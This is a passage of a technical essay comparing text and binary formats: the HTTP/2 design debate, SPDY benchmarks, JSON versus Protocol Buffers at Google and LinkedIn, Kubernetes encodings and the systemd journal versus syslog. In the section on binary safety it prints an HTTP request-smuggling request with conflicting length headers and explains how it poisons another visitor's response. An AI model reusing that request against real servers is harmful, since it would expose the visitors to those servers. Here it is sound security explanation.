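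Several people in the thread expected debugging tools for a binary format to be easy to build. David Morris thought a plugin for Wireshark, a program that captures and displays network traffic, would not be "rocket science", and Chan pointed to two existing tools for SPDY. Peon (2013), one of SPDY's designers, wrote that text is "surprisingly, not easier to debug". Any editor can open a text message, but the reader still has to work out how a program would parse it, which is slow and error-prone because the text can be ambiguous. Peon also expected a binary parser and a display tool together to need less code than most text parsers. He was defending his own design from experience and gave no measurements, though later security research supports his point about ambiguity.

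Tim Bray, who later edited the JSON standard, considered text easier to debug but was willing to give it up for a substantial gain in performance, and he asked how large the gain was. James Snell replied that the drafts so far cut header overhead by around 50% without compression, and that the work was far from finished. His figure was for header size, and halving header size doesn't make pages load twice as fast.

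Nottingham (2013), who chaired the group, pointed out that Bray's question combined the encoding of headers with framing, and the benefit of smaller messages with that of easier parsing. Size was easy to measure, but the savings in parsing depended on the software and how people deployed it. Nottingham's own proposal for headers had used text until a few days earlier, when he began packing each character into seven bits instead of eight. This saved 12.5% but meant that an ordinary editor could no longer display the headers.

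Nottingham also passed on a rule from an older member of the IETF that a text protocol is nice to have but shouldn't be the deciding factor in a design. He agreed, but concluded that the community would need "excellent" tools for analysing and debugging HTTP, and warned that he meant more than a Wireshark plugin. The rule therefore shifted the work of making messages readable from the protocol to whoever had to write the tools.

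Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote the web cache Varnish, objected to HTTP/2 on different grounds. In May 2014 he asked the group to abandon the draft. He complained in the message, quoted in Slashdot's *PHK*, that the group had taken a prototype and tried to "goldplate over the warts and mistakes in it". In October 2023, when HTTP/2 had been a standard for eight years, he called it "a solid disappointment" in *On the deck-chairs of HTTP/2*, an essay for the Varnish project, now called Vinyl Cache. One lost packet now delayed everything on the connection. As far as he knew, hardly anyone had got useful results from the system for ranking streams by importance, or from server push, which let a server send files before the browser asked for them. He advised operators to turn HTTP/2 off unless they had solid numbers showing that it helped.

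Kamp was right about the ranking system, which the 2022 revision of the standard deprecated. But his list doesn't include Pablo's complaint, and everything on the list would apply equally to a text protocol that mixed many streams on one connection.

### How much faster was it?

In Google's first tests, 25 leading sites loaded up to 55% faster with SPDY over simulated home connections. *A comparison of SPDY and HTTP performance* (2012), by Padhye and Nielsen at Microsoft, reports that SPDY cut the load time of a dummy page by 39% on a simulated 10-megabit link with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. But their web server's default settings made HTTP open a new connection for every file, which favoured SPDY. Guy Podjarny of the content delivery network Akamai tested real sites that year and, according to Slashdot's *SPDY Not As Speedy As Hyped?*, found SPDY only marginally faster than encrypted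 HTTP.

Wang and colleagues investigated why such results disagreed. They connected a client and a server on a campus network and artificially varied the conditions: round trips of 20 to 200 milliseconds, bandwidths of 1 and 10 megabits a second, packet loss from zero to 2%, and pages of 2 to 512 objects. HTTP could use up to six connections at once, as in a real browser, while SPDY used one. They ran each test five times and took the median.

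The first tests transferred files as fast as the network allowed, without the work a browser does to display a page. On copies of the 200 home pages, SPDY was faster for about 70% of pages and twice as fast for half. But a real browser has to process one file before it learns that it needs the next, so the team built a tool that recorded these dependencies and the browser's computing time and replayed them identically for both protocols. In these replays, the improvement fell to 7% on slower links with long round trips, and SPDY made little difference on fast links with short round trips. For the worst-affected fifth of pages, long round trips made SPDY at least 6% slower.

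Most of SPDY's effect, good or bad, came from its use of a single connection. This let the server put several small files in one packet, and it reduced packet loss because six connections weren't competing with one another. But when packets were lost for other reasons, TCP slowed SPDY's only connection, but only one of HTTP's six. At 2% loss, HTTP beat SPDY by about half. After the team changed TCP so that one connection behaved like six, packet loss was no longer decisive.

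The researchers didn't measure header compression, because they expected little from it. They didn't test binary encoding separately either, but we can estimate its effect on size. The SPDY server in the study sent frames of up to 4 kilobytes. A text protocol could begin such a frame with a line like `4096 DATA 0 1`, which takes 15 bytes with its line ending, compared with 9 for the header of an HTTP/2 frame. The six extra bytes add about 0.15% to a full frame, which is too little to matter for load time, so interleaving could have worked almost as well with text labels. Nottingham had said in 2013 that text framing was possible, although he suspected it would add a fair overhead in size and processing.

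Faster processing may be a better reason for the binary format. Tarreau was worried about load balancers, and timing page loads on one idle server can't measure how many more requests a busy server could handle with binary. Header compression saves bytes, as the 13-byte request shows, but it would have made the headers unreadable even if the frames around them had been text.

HTTP/2 fixed the wasteful use of connections. McManus reported that in Firefox, the share of connections with only one request fell from 74% to 25%. HTTP/2 couldn't fix the delay after a lost packet, because TCP holds back all later bytes, including those for other streams, until the missing ones arrive. HTTP/3, a standard since 2022, therefore replaces TCP with QUIC, a newer transport that tracks each stream separately. HTTP/3 is also binary, a choice that was hardly in dispute by then.

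### Is binary safer?

Tarreau's remark about insecure parsing turned out to be more important than the thread suggested. Large websites often have a front-end server that receives requests from many visitors and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. HTTP/1.1 places requests one after another on that connection, with nothing between them, so both servers must agree on where each one ends. This request, adapted from an attack that Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025), describes, makes them disagree:

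```
POST /search HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
Content-Length: 28
Transfer-Encoding : chunked

0

GET /old HTTP/1.1
X: y
```

This request marks its end in two ways. `Content-Length` gives the body as 28 bytes, which runs from the 0 to the final y. `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` means the body comes in pieces, each with its own length, and ends with a piece of length 0. The attacker has put a space before the colon in the `Transfer-Encoding` header. A strict front end ignores the malformed header, counts 28 bytes and forwards everything as one request. A lenient back end accepts the header, stops at the 0 and keeps the remaining 23 bytes as the start of the next request. When another visitor's request arrives, the back end adds it to the leftover text and responds with `/old`. With more harmful leftover text, the attacker can send that visitor malicious code or collect a response meant for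 someone else.

A person could read every character of this message and still not know what it would do, because that depends on how two particular programs treat a space.

Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, found the flaw in current systems. One case inside Cloudflare's network exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Another, at Akamai, took 65 days to resolve fully after Kettle contacted the company. Amazon's cloud division knew about a related problem in its load balancer but kept the default behaviour because it didn't want to break old clients that send malformed requests. The work earned Kettle and his collaborators just over $350,000 in rewards.

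Every HTTP/2 frame carries its length in the first three bytes. Kettle argues that this nearly eliminates the attack if the servers use HTTP/2 end to end. Many front ends, however, accept HTTP/2 from the browser and rewrite the request as HTTP/1.1 for the back end. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another way to specify a request's length, and the servers may use different ones.

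Jeffries (2025), in *What about http 1 must die?*, responded on behalf of Squid, a long-established web proxy. Jeffries, who had also taken part in the 2013 thread, called Kettle's paper a list of theoretical flaws that might occur in a badly designed server, and noted that the HTTP/1.1 standard already forbids several of the behaviours involved. The flaws are hard to call theoretical given the cases at Cloudflare and Akamai. But Jeffries is right that strict parsing prevents many of the attacks, and Kettle agrees that they all exploit mistakes in particular programs. They disagree about whether thousands of programs will ever be strict enough.

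This attack is possible because HTTP/1.1 offers several ways to give a message's length and servers accept slightly malformed input. A text protocol could also prevent it by requiring a single byte count and rejecting everything else. Such strictness is easier to achieve in a binary format, which has no optional spaces or alternative spellings, and it was easier for HTTP/2 because there were no old clients to accommodate.

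HTTP/2 introduced new weaknesses, mostly ways to overload a server. In 2023 attackers used Rapid Reset, in which a client opens a stream and immediately cancels it, thousands of times. Each request takes the client almost no effort, but the server has already begun work on it. Kamp blamed the standard for setting no initial limit on simultaneous streams. A limit doesn't stop this attack, though, because a cancelled stream no longer counts towards it. Varnish's developers instead limited how often a client could cancel. In August 2025 Varnish Software's *HTTP/2 Made You Reset Attack Security* (2025) warned of a variant that got past this defence by making the server cancel the streams.

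In another attack, published in 2024, the attacker sends a block of headers that never ends. The server has to keep storing and decompressing the block because later headers may depend on it. According to http.dev, the attack affected Node.js, Apache and the Go language's standard web library, among others.

These flaws come from features that made HTTP/2 fast, such as easy cancellation and shared compression, and HTTP/1.1 has overload attacks too. Overload makes a server unavailable for a while, which for most sites is less serious than the HTTP/1.1 attacks that make a server misinterpret requests and may give a stranger access to a visitor's account.

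### Encryption had already hidden the text

*HTTP 2.0 marks the end of an era* expresses a more general form of Pablo's regret. The early web was easy for people to read but less efficient for machines to process. By the time of HTTP/2, the web had grown so large that efficiency mattered more than readability. According to the post, people could read HTTP/1.1 messages as they were sent over the network.

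That was true only without encryption. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, hides text and binary headers equally well from anyone watching the network. Stenberg argues in *http2 explained* that, because of compression and encryption, "you won't see text over the wire anyway". In 2013 much of the web was still unencrypted, so Pablo could have read it. Browser makers then chose to support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. By the third quarter of 2026, 95.1% of requests to Cloudflare used HTTPS.

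The wire format makes little difference to developers working at either end of an encrypted connection. A browser's developer tools list the same header names and values for every version of HTTP. Jeffries thinks the time to stop sending HTTP/1 is fast approaching, but expects its syntax to survive as a way of displaying all the later versions to people. Wang and colleagues had to turn off encryption to examine SPDY's frames in captured traffic, but could then decode the binary from the specification alone.

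Encryption is only part of the explanation, because some companies leave the traffic between their own servers unencrypted. An engineer who captures that traffic can read HTTP/1.1 immediately, but needs a decoder and a recording from the start of the connection to read HTTP/2.

### Who still sends text?

TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports each HTTP version's share of all requests to Cloudflare, including those from automated programs. *HTTP protocol mix* (2026) covers only phone visits to about 95,000 sites.

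| Version | Format | All requests, Q3 2025 | All requests, Q3 2026 | Phone visits, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/1.x | text | 26.55% | 27.37% | 10.6% |
| HTTP/2 | binary | 50.47% | 52.46% | 55.2% |
| HTTP/3 | binary | 22.98% | 20.17% | 34.2% |

The text format accounts for more than a quarter of all requests but only about a tenth of those from people on phones. TechnologyChecker attributes much of the difference to bots, which often rely on old software libraries and made 35.5% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every bot. According to http.dev, Google's crawler uses the text-based HTTP/1.1 for most requests, while OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot use the binary HTTP/2. Programs now send a larger share of their requests as text than people's browsers do, because the format still works and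 nobody has updated the programs.

The table also leaves out the connections from a site's front end to the servers behind it. In August 2025 Kettle listed nginx, Akamai, Fastly and Amazon's CloudFront as unable to use HTTP/2 on those connections, so they could still receive a request in binary and forward it as text.

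## When does replacing JSON with a binary format pay?

HTTP/2 changed the headers and framing of web messages but left their bodies alone, so a company can still send JSON inside binary frames. Many companies do this even between their own servers, where loading one page may set off dozens of calls between programs and people read almost none of them. The gains that companies report from replacing JSON there range from decoding 33 times as fast to handling less than 2% more requests per server.

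### Where JSON's cost lies

JSON repeats every field name in every record. In the 37-byte Ada record, the names and their quotation marks take up 18 bytes. The receiver also has to compare each name with the ones it knows to identify the field.

JSON numbers take a lot of work to read for their length. To read 150, a program takes the 1, multiplies it by ten and adds 5, then multiplies by ten again and adds 0. Fractions are harder, because the program has to find the binary number closest to a decimal such as 3.1416. It must also reject numbers that JSON doesn't allow, such as 012 and .1.

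Finding the delimiters also takes work. A comma may end a value or be part of a string, so the parser has to track quotation marks and check whether a backslash escapes each one. To read only the tenth field, it still has to scan the first nine.

Langdale and Lemire (2019), in *Parsing Gigabytes of JSON per Second*, estimated what each of these jobs costs in their own parser, simdjson. They fitted a formula to 14 test files on a 2015 Intel processor:

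cycles ≈ 19 × F + 11 × S + 0.92 × B

F is the number of fractions in the file, S is the number of delimiters and values, and B is the number of bytes. One test file lists 10,001 random fractions, each about 15 bytes long with its comma. By the formula, each fraction takes about 55 cycles: 19 for the conversion, 22 for finding the number and its comma, and 14 for reading the bytes. A binary format can store the same fraction in eight bytes that the processor loads directly. *Simplicity Scales* (Sampson, Saito and Chan, 2026) puts a direct load at three or four cycles.

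Protocol Buffers avoids most of this work by sending field numbers, lengths and binary values, but it saves little on long text. Binary formats such as MessagePack and CBOR work without a schema, so their messages have to include the field names.

JSON's critics tend to overlook that varints, the variable-length integers in Protocol Buffers, can also be slow to decode. To find the end of a varint, the decoder has to check the top bit of every byte. Modern processors predict the results of these checks, and a wrong prediction wastes 10 to 20 cycles. Kenton Varda, who used to maintain Protocol Buffers at Google, has said that the inventor called varints "a poorly-chosen format due to excessive branching" in their own notes.

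Sampson and colleagues' own format, Bebop, gives every number a fixed size instead. They timed the decoding of an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that AI systems use to represent the meaning of a text. JSON took 4,690 nanoseconds with simdjson, Protocol Buffers took 111 and Bebop took 2.8. Bebop's decoder only records where the numbers are in memory, and a list half as long took just as much time, so the 42-fold gap between JSON and Protocol Buffers is more informative, although embeddings are close to the worst case for JSON. Fixed sizes waste space on small numbers. An order full of them took 1,240 bytes in Bebop and 423 in Protocol Buffers.

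### How much time goes into conversion

A format that is many times faster can still make little difference to the program that uses it. The best evidence on how much time large companies spend on conversion comes from Google, where Karandikar and colleagues studied Protocol Buffers across its data centres. Google's profiling system samples machines and records which program is running, which functions it is executing and how many processor cycles they take. A second tool sampled random machines for several seconds each and recorded the sizes and field types of randomly chosen messages.

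Protocol Buffers operations took 9.6% of all processor cycles, up from around 5% in a 2015 study. C++ accounted for most of this work, with serialization taking 1.25% of all cycles and deserialization 2.2%, or 3.45% together. The rest of the 9.6% went to other languages and other work inside the library.

Calls between programs accounted for 35.2% of the serialization cycles and 16.3% of the deserialization cycles. Other uses, such as storing data, accounted for the rest. If those shares hold for C++, converting messages for these calls took only about 0.8% of Google's cycles.

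In the study, 56% of messages were 32 bytes or less, which is shorter than the Ada record in JSON, and 93% were 512 bytes or less. A small message sent in its own packet also needs at least 40 bytes of addressing and delivery headers, so a more compact encoding saves a smaller share of the traffic than the message sizes suggest. Small fields are still slow to process. In the researchers' tests, the processor handled large blocks of text or raw data 100 to 500 times faster per byte. *RPCAcc* (2024) also identifies encoding and decoding as among the slowest parts of serialization, especially for small fields.

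Google's figures measure how much computing a binary format uses, though people sometimes cite them as an argument for binary formats. The study didn't run the same traffic in JSON, so the 9.6% isn't a saving that Google made or that another company could expect. JSON might have used far more computing, but the study didn't measure that.

Facebook's figures have the same limitation. *Accelerometer* (Sriraman and Dhanotia, 2020) profiled seven of Facebook's most important services, including the web servers, news feed, advertising and caching, as they served real users at peak load. An internal tool sorted the recorded function calls into categories such as compression and serialization. Some services spent as little as 18% of their cycles on their actual task. Karandikar and colleagues report that serialization and deserialization averaged just over 6% of cycles across the seven services.

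These shares limit how much time a faster format can save. If a program spends a fraction *f* of its time on conversion and a new format makes conversion *k* times as fast, the program saves *f* × (1 − 1/*k*) of its time. A program that spends 6% of its time on conversion can't save more than 6%. But Langdale and Lemire cite an estimate that some programs for analysing large datasets spend 80–90% of their time parsing JSON, and those could become several times faster.

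Atlassian reported that switching the cached data in its issue tracker, Jira, from JSON to Protocol Buffers made the data about 80% smaller and decoding roughly 33 times as fast. The total time to fetch an issue fell by only about 20%, probably because decoding and moving the data had taken only around a fifth of that time. The smaller data also let Atlassian run fewer cache servers.

Even a small saving in processor time is worthwhile at a large enough company. A 1% saving frees 1,000 machines at a company that runs 100,000, but none at a company that runs three.

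### LinkedIn and the 60%

LinkedIn is the most frequently cited company to have replaced JSON. Its services communicated through its own framework, Rest.li, which used JSON by default for more than 50,000 endpoints (the addresses at which programs can call a service). InfoQ's *LinkedIn Adopts Protocol Buffers for Microservices Integration and Reduces Latency* reports that LinkedIn's engineers chose Protocol Buffers after comparing several formats for size, speed and language support.

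The main difficulty was the schemas. Rest.li already described its data in its own schema language, so the engineers generated symbol tables that programs could use to build a Protocol Buffers schema at runtime. A symbol table lists the names in the data and gives each one a number that can be sent in its place. Servers fetched the tables they needed and kept copies. Phone apps and web pages had numbered versions built in, because LinkedIn can't count on every user to update an app at once. The engineers then switched clients over gradually, using an HTTP header to specify the format each client requested.

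Average throughput rose by 6.25% for responses and 1.77% for requests, so 94 servers could produce the responses that had previously needed 100. For large payloads, response time fell by up to 60%.

Many readers know only the 60% figure. InfoQ's headline gives the latency reduction as "up to 60%" without mentioning large payloads, and DZone's *Improving Efficiency* also omits "up to", stating that LinkedIn "improved its latency by 60%". According to Sampson and colleagues, the figure refers to P99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, so it describes some of the slowest requests for some of the largest messages.

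DZone also notes that LinkedIn's latency chart came from a benchmark under heavy load, which can make a small saving look dramatic. Suppose requests arrive at random at a server that is busy 90% of the time, and each one needs a millisecond of work. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is the work per request divided by the share of time the server is idle, which gives 10 milliseconds. If a new format cuts the work by 5.9%, equivalent to a 6.25% gain in throughput, the server is busy about 85% of the time and the average response time falls by more than a third, to 6.2 milliseconds. LinkedIn's servers are more complicated than this, but its 60% drop in latency and 6.25% gain in throughput could both come from a fairly modest saving.

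LinkedIn later decided to replace Rest.li itself with gRPC, Google's system for calls between programs, which normally sends Protocol Buffers over HTTP/2. *gRPC Migration Automation at LinkedIn* (Ramgopal and Chen) gives several reasons besides performance. Rest.li couldn't stream data or set deadlines for responses. It worked well mainly in Java, while LinkedIn was writing more and more software in other languages. Hardly anyone outside the company helped maintain it.

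LinkedIn's executives rejected a manual conversion from Rest.li, which would have occupied many developers for three years. The engineers instead automated the move for about 2,000 services and planned to complete it in two or three quarters, running both systems side by side. They first tried it on the busy service that supplies member profiles. Response times improved, but memory use rose slightly because each server ran both systems. Removing Rest.li entirely afterwards would mean changing another 20 million lines of code. The earlier change from JSON took little work by comparison, because the format was hidden inside a framework that every service already used.

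### Compressing JSON or parsing it faster

A company that finds JSON too large or too slow can also keep it and compress it, or use a better parser. Viotti and Kinderkhedia (2022), in *A Benchmark of JSON-compatible Binary Serialization Specifications*, tested the first remedy on 27 real documents with 13 binary formats. Two of their documents, with sizes in bytes, show how much depends on the content:

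| Document | JSON | JSON with gzip | Protocol Buffers | Protocol Buffers with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé of a programmer | 3,048 | 1,556 | 2,225 | 1,370 |
| Settings for a testing tool | 1,507 | 649 | 109 | 129 |

Gzip, the usual compression on the web, replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. The résumé is mostly prose, which gzip can shorten but Protocol Buffers can't, so the compressed JSON is much smaller than the uncompressed binary. The settings file is mostly long names with true-or-false values. Protocol Buffers leaves out the names, which makes the binary much smaller than the compressed JSON. Compressing the 109-byte binary makes it larger, because gzip adds some bytes and there is little repetition to remove.

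Across all 27 documents, uncompressed Protocol Buffers was smaller than compressed JSON by a median of 67%, but larger in six cases. Compressed Protocol Buffers was smaller than compressed JSON every time, by a median of 46%. The binary formats without schemas did much worse. Uncompressed MessagePack was larger than compressed JSON in 13 of the 27 cases, so a company that already compresses its JSON may gain nothing by switching to MessagePack.

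The benchmark slightly overstates the advantage of binary formats over compressed JSON, because compression usually enlarged documents under 100 bytes and the benchmark used the enlarged versions. An engineer would send the originals instead. ASN.1's packed encoding, for example, had a median advantage of 71.4% over plain JSON and 75.5% over compressed JSON. The second figure could be higher only because compression had made some of the JSON larger.

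Viotti and Kinderkhedia measured only size. They argue that speed depends more on the software than on the format, and that slow connections take so long to transfer data that computing time hardly matters. Sampson and colleagues instead assume that data-centre networks have sped up much faster than processors. Both can be right, depending on the network. Gzip removes about 1,500 bytes from the résumé, which saves 1.2 milliseconds on a 10-megabit home connection but only 1.2 microseconds on a 10-gigabit link between servers. Gzip typically compresses some tens of megabytes a second, so compressing the résumé takes perhaps 50 to 100 microseconds. It therefore saves time on the home connection but wastes time in the data centre, where the receiver would also have to decompress the text before parsing it.

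Faster parsing is more useful between servers. Most parsers work through JSON one character at a time. Simdjson uses instructions that compare 32 characters at once, and it finds all the delimiters in a first pass before converting the values. In Langdale and Lemire's tests, it parsed six of the test files at more than 2 gigabytes a second on one processor core, and one of those at 3 gigabytes a second. RapidJSON, a well-regarded older parser, rarely exceeded half a gigabyte a second. A 10-gigabit link delivers at most 1.25 gigabytes a second, so for many files one core could keep up with the network.

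*On-Demand JSON* (2023) reports that several databases, including ClickHouse and StarRocks, have adopted the simdjson parser. It also describes parsers that save more time by skipping the parts of a document that the program doesn't request. A company can install a better parser on its own, but switching to a new format requires others to change too.

These results may not apply to messages between services. Langdale and Lemire excluded files under 50 kilobytes, while 93% of Google's messages were at most 512 bytes. With messages that small, starting the parser and allocating memory may take longer than reading the text. Faster parsing also helps less with numbers. By the formula above, simdjson reads the file of random fractions at only about 1 gigabyte a second, and it took 42 times as long as Protocol Buffers to decode the embedding.

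For small messages, a company may save more by changing how it sends them than by changing their format. Slides from a 2026 talk, published by USENIX, describe a cache service run by Momento, where gRPC added about 100 bytes of wrapping to each request, about three times the size of a 32-byte message. Momento got 20–30% more throughput from the connection between its routers and its storage by sending many messages through one long-lived stream.

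### Why public interfaces kept JSON

All the companies above changed messages between programs they controlled. Interfaces for outside developers have mostly stayed with JSON. Buf (2023), which sells tools for Protocol Buffers, acknowledges that most programming interfaces still use JSON.

A company can change an internal format by updating the programs at both ends. If it changes a public format, it can't update its customers' programs, so it would have to support the old format alongside the new one for years. Outside developers can also try a JSON interface within minutes, from a command line or any programming language. With a binary interface, they first have to find the schema and generate code from it. Switching would save the company processor time but leave most of the extra work to its customers.

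The gain may also be smaller for browsers, the most common clients of public interfaces. The System Design Newsletter reports a test in which Protocol Buffers was six times as fast as JSON between two Java programs but only 4% faster than compressed JSON between JavaScript and Java. Browsers run JavaScript, and JavaScript engines come with a highly optimized JSON parser, while a Protocol Buffers decoder usually has to run as ordinary JavaScript.

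SoundCloud, the music service, avoided most of these problems by choosing its first cases carefully. The company's *Announcing Twinagle* describes the early conversion of a service that had enough traffic to make the change worthwhile and only one client to update. OpenSearch, a search engine that companies install on their own servers, can't choose its clients this way, so it kept its JSON interface and added a faster one that uses Protocol Buffers.

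### Both formats in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running programs across large groups of servers, uses both kinds of format for the same data. An administrator describes the desired state in a file, usually in YAML, a text format that holds the same kinds of data as JSON with less punctuation. Part of such a file might look like this:

```
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
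metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
```

This specifies three running copies of a program called "web". To get five, the administrator changes the last line and runs a command-line tool, which converts the file to JSON and sends it to the central API server. The server checks the request and saves it in a database as Protocol Buffers. Other components read the change from the API server, also as Protocol Buffers, choose machines for the two new copies and start them. If the administrator later asks what is running, the answer comes back as text.

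Each client uses an HTTP header to tell the API server which format it wants, as at LinkedIn. The binary version starts with the bytes 6b 38 73 00, which spell "k8s" (short for Kubernetes) followed by a zero byte. A small wrapper then names the kind of object and its version, so the receiver knows which schema to use. An administrator has to see these details only if the API server fails and somebody has to read the database directly.

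Message volume explains the split. An administrator may change a file a few times a day, but every machine in the group reports that it is still alive every ten seconds by default. The largest group that Kubernetes officially supports has 5,000 machines, so it produces 500 of these reports a second even when idle. The same project maintains the API server and the main components and publishes their schemas with each release.

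Kubernetes doesn't use Protocol Buffers for everything, though. Users can define new kinds of object while the system is running, such as a "Database" with its own fields. The API server has no compiled Protocol Buffers code for these kinds, so it sends and stores the objects as JSON. In December 2024, Kubernetes added experimental support for CBOR, a binary format that needs no schema. Viotti and Kinderkhedia found CBOR a median of 22.5% smaller than JSON, compared with 70.6% for Protocol Buffers, so letting users define their own fields still means larger messages.

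### Schemas and the cost of lost readability

Formats that leave out field names, whether binary or text, depend on both sides agreeing about the fields. Meta (2022) describes a text format in its data platform that identified each value only by its position in the row. Engineers could add columns only at the end. If they removed one from the middle, every later value moved into the wrong column, and programs could no longer decode the row. Protocol Buffers' field numbers prevent this problem, but somebody still has to make sure no team reuses an old number for a new field.

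At Tinder, a working group took on that job. It moved the company's schemas into two shared repositories, one for messages between the app and the servers and one for internal messages, and wrote a style guide for them. Buf argues that shared schemas are a better reason to adopt Protocol Buffers than speed. Buf has an interest in this claim because it sells tools for managing schemas, but the argument fits LinkedIn's experience, where good support for many programming languages mattered more than a few percent of throughput. The argument is weaker as a case for binary messages, because a company can write schemas for JSON too.

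The effect of losing readability is harder to measure. When an audience member at Ramgopal and Chen's talk asked whether the move to gRPC had made faults harder to find, Ramgopal said that there had been a few incidents, but that the average times to notice and repair a fault were largely unaffected. During the move, the engineers had automated many of the alerts and dashboards, added more logging and tracing, and built a tool that matched new errors with recent changes. Ramgopal gave no figures, and he was discussing this later move rather than the original switch from JSON. Still, his answer suggests that a company can make up for unreadable messages if it builds the right tools. LinkedIn had a central team to build them and thousands of services that could use them. A developer at another company who gets an unexpected answer from a public interface can't see those dashboards, and often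 has only the message itself to work from.

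## Should system logs be plain text or binary?

A log is a program's record of what it has done, and nobody reads most of it. A message between servers normally goes to a program that is waiting for it and has the right decoder. But a person may open a log months after it was written, from a machine that no longer starts, and without the program that wrote it. The case for text should therefore be stronger for logs than for messages, but logs also take up far more storage because companies keep them.

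### One login in two formats

On Unix systems, including Linux, programs traditionally send log entries to syslog, a service that adds them to text files. If a user called harald logs in to a machine called waldi, the line might look like this:

```
Nov 18 09:14:07 waldi systemd-logind[4711]: User harald logged in
```

It gives the time, the machine, the program with its process number, and a sentence for people. It doesn't give the year or the time zone.

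Most Linux systems now use systemd, a program that starts and supervises the others. In November 2011 two of its developers, Lennart Poettering and Kay Sievers, proposed a binary log called the journal. Their announcement, systemd's *Introducing the Journal*, shows the same login as a record with 16 fields, including these:

```
MESSAGE=User harald logged in
PRIORITY=6
LOGIN_USER=500
_HOSTNAME=waldi
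_PID=4711
_UID=0
_EXE=/lib/systemd/systemd-logind
```

This is how a tool displays the record, but on disk the journal stores each distinct field, such as `_HOSTNAME=waldi`, only once. Every entry that needs the field points to the field's position in the file. An index of the fields lets a tool find all the entries from one program without reading the others.

The journal itself adds the fields that start with an underscore, using information from the operating system, so a program can't fake them. Syslog records whatever a program sends without checking it, so any program on the machine can identify itself as the Apache web server with process number 4711.

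### The reasons for a binary journal

Poettering and Sievers wanted programs to be able to read logs reliably. To count logins in a text log, an administrator has to search for words such as "logged in", and the search fails if a developer rewords the message. In the journal, a developer can give each type of event a random 128-bit identifier that stays the same when the wording changes, much like FTP's reply codes, which had separated the part for programs from the part for people. Changes to text logs can still cause problems for programs that read them. *Issues to be aware of for bookworm*, part of the notes for version 12 of the Linux system Debian, warns that rsyslog, a widely used version of syslog, now writes more precise timestamps, so administrators might have to change their own rules for scanning the logs.

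The developers also wanted faster searches. They planned to show the last ten or so log lines of a service whenever an administrator checked its status. In a text file without an index, search time grows in proportion to the number of entries, while in the journal it grows with the logarithm of that number. With a million entries, a search could check up to a million lines in the text file but would take about 20 steps in the journal.

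Their third reason was that intruders often edit logs to hide a break-in. The proposed journal would give each entry a hash, a short value calculated from the entry and the hash before it. If an intruder changed an old entry, all the later hashes would be wrong. But an intruder in full control of the machine could recalculate them, so an administrator would have to keep saving the latest hash somewhere safe. *First Impression of Journald*, from the competing rsyslog project, called the chain "simply broken" and said it would give administrators a false sense of security. The current format supports a stronger method, Forward Secure Sealing. The machine seals the log at intervals with a key that it then replaces and erases, so an intruder can't produce valid seals for earlier entries.

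Most of this doesn't require a binary log. In the reader comments under *The Journal* (2011) on the Linux news site LWN, one programmer described starting a patch to add the same kind of hash to the end of each text line. In *I don't like the approach*, dskoll (2011), an administrator, already kept indexes in separate files so that ordinary tools could still search the text if the indexes went missing. Binary storage does make it easier to put everything in one file and to include data such as a disk's health report or a copy of a crashed program's memory.

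### Reading the log of a broken machine

The critics worried most about needing to read the log when little else worked. One LWN reader complained of an "undocumented binary format that can only be read by a single tool". Poettering and Sievers had written that they didn't plan to standardize the format and would change it as they saw fit. They had published a description by October 2012, according to a message quoted in *systemd journal documentation* (Miller, 2012). But in the current version, systemd's *Journal File Format*, the code is still the final authority if it and the description disagree.

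A commenter on the Slashdot story *Red Hat's Linux Changes Raise New Questions* described an administrator who starts a broken machine from a rescue disk and finds that the disk lacks the tool for reading the journal. This was a serious objection in 2011, when no rescue disk had the tool. It is weaker now because most Linux systems include the tool, which can read journal files from another machine's disk.

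If a few bytes of a text log are damaged, the reader loses a line or two and can continue after the next line break. In the journal, many entries may point to the damaged field. In a bug report quoted by rahulsundaram (2014) in *The Grumpy Editor's guide to surviving the systemd debate*, the developers answered that the program that reads the journal recovers whatever is still valid. Nobody in these discussions measured how much it recovers.

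Some readers thought the critics had already given up the plain-text logs they were defending. In *Thank you*, niner (2011) asked whether anyone really kept logs as plain text forever. niner already compressed old logs, needed a special program to read them and could not recover a corrupted file, but had never found that a problem. The comparison with binary logs works for old files, but syslog usually leaves the newest file uncompressed, and that file is the most likely to explain a crash. The newest entries are also at risk in the journal, which by default can wait up to five minutes before forcing ordinary messages onto the disk. A text log can have the same delay, depending on its settings.

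### What Linux distributions chose

Linux users normally install a distribution, a collection of Linux software such as Fedora or Debian. Poettering and Sievers had always expected some administrators to run syslog beside the journal, and distributions could try the new format while keeping the old one. Fedora 19 stored every log entry twice, once in the journal and once in rsyslog's text file. The Fedora Project's *No Default Syslog* then proposed leaving rsyslog out of the basic installation of version 20, which would save space and start the machine slightly faster. Administrators could still search the logs for a word by typing `journalctl | grep word`, which prints the journal as text and searches that. Several programs that read the text file needed changes, including fail2ban, which blocks addresses after repeated failed logins.

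Debian kept both plain-text and binary logs by default until version 12, released in 2023. Michael, the maintainer of rsyslog, argued in *[RFC] changes to rsyslog* that the journal covered the basics well and that dropping rsyslog would make the default installation leaner. In *Re: /var/log/dmeg* (2026), a user on a Debian mailing list was still asking why anyone would have made that change.

| Distribution | Default logs |
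|---|---|
| Fedora, since version 20 | journal |
| Debian, since version 12 | journal |
| SUSE Linux, since version 15 | journal |
| Ubuntu | journal and text files |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | journal, which passes entries to rsyslog for lasting text files |

Varghese's *Systemd, but no journald, in new SUSE release* (2014) reported that SUSE had adopted systemd in version 12 but kept rsyslog for logging. SUSE's later move away from the text log affected other companies' products. Hitachi's *Syslog output when SUSE Linux 15 or later is used*, part of a software manual, explains how to bring the text log back. Ubuntu runs journald and rsyslog independently, according to Packt's *Understanding journald on Ubuntu*.

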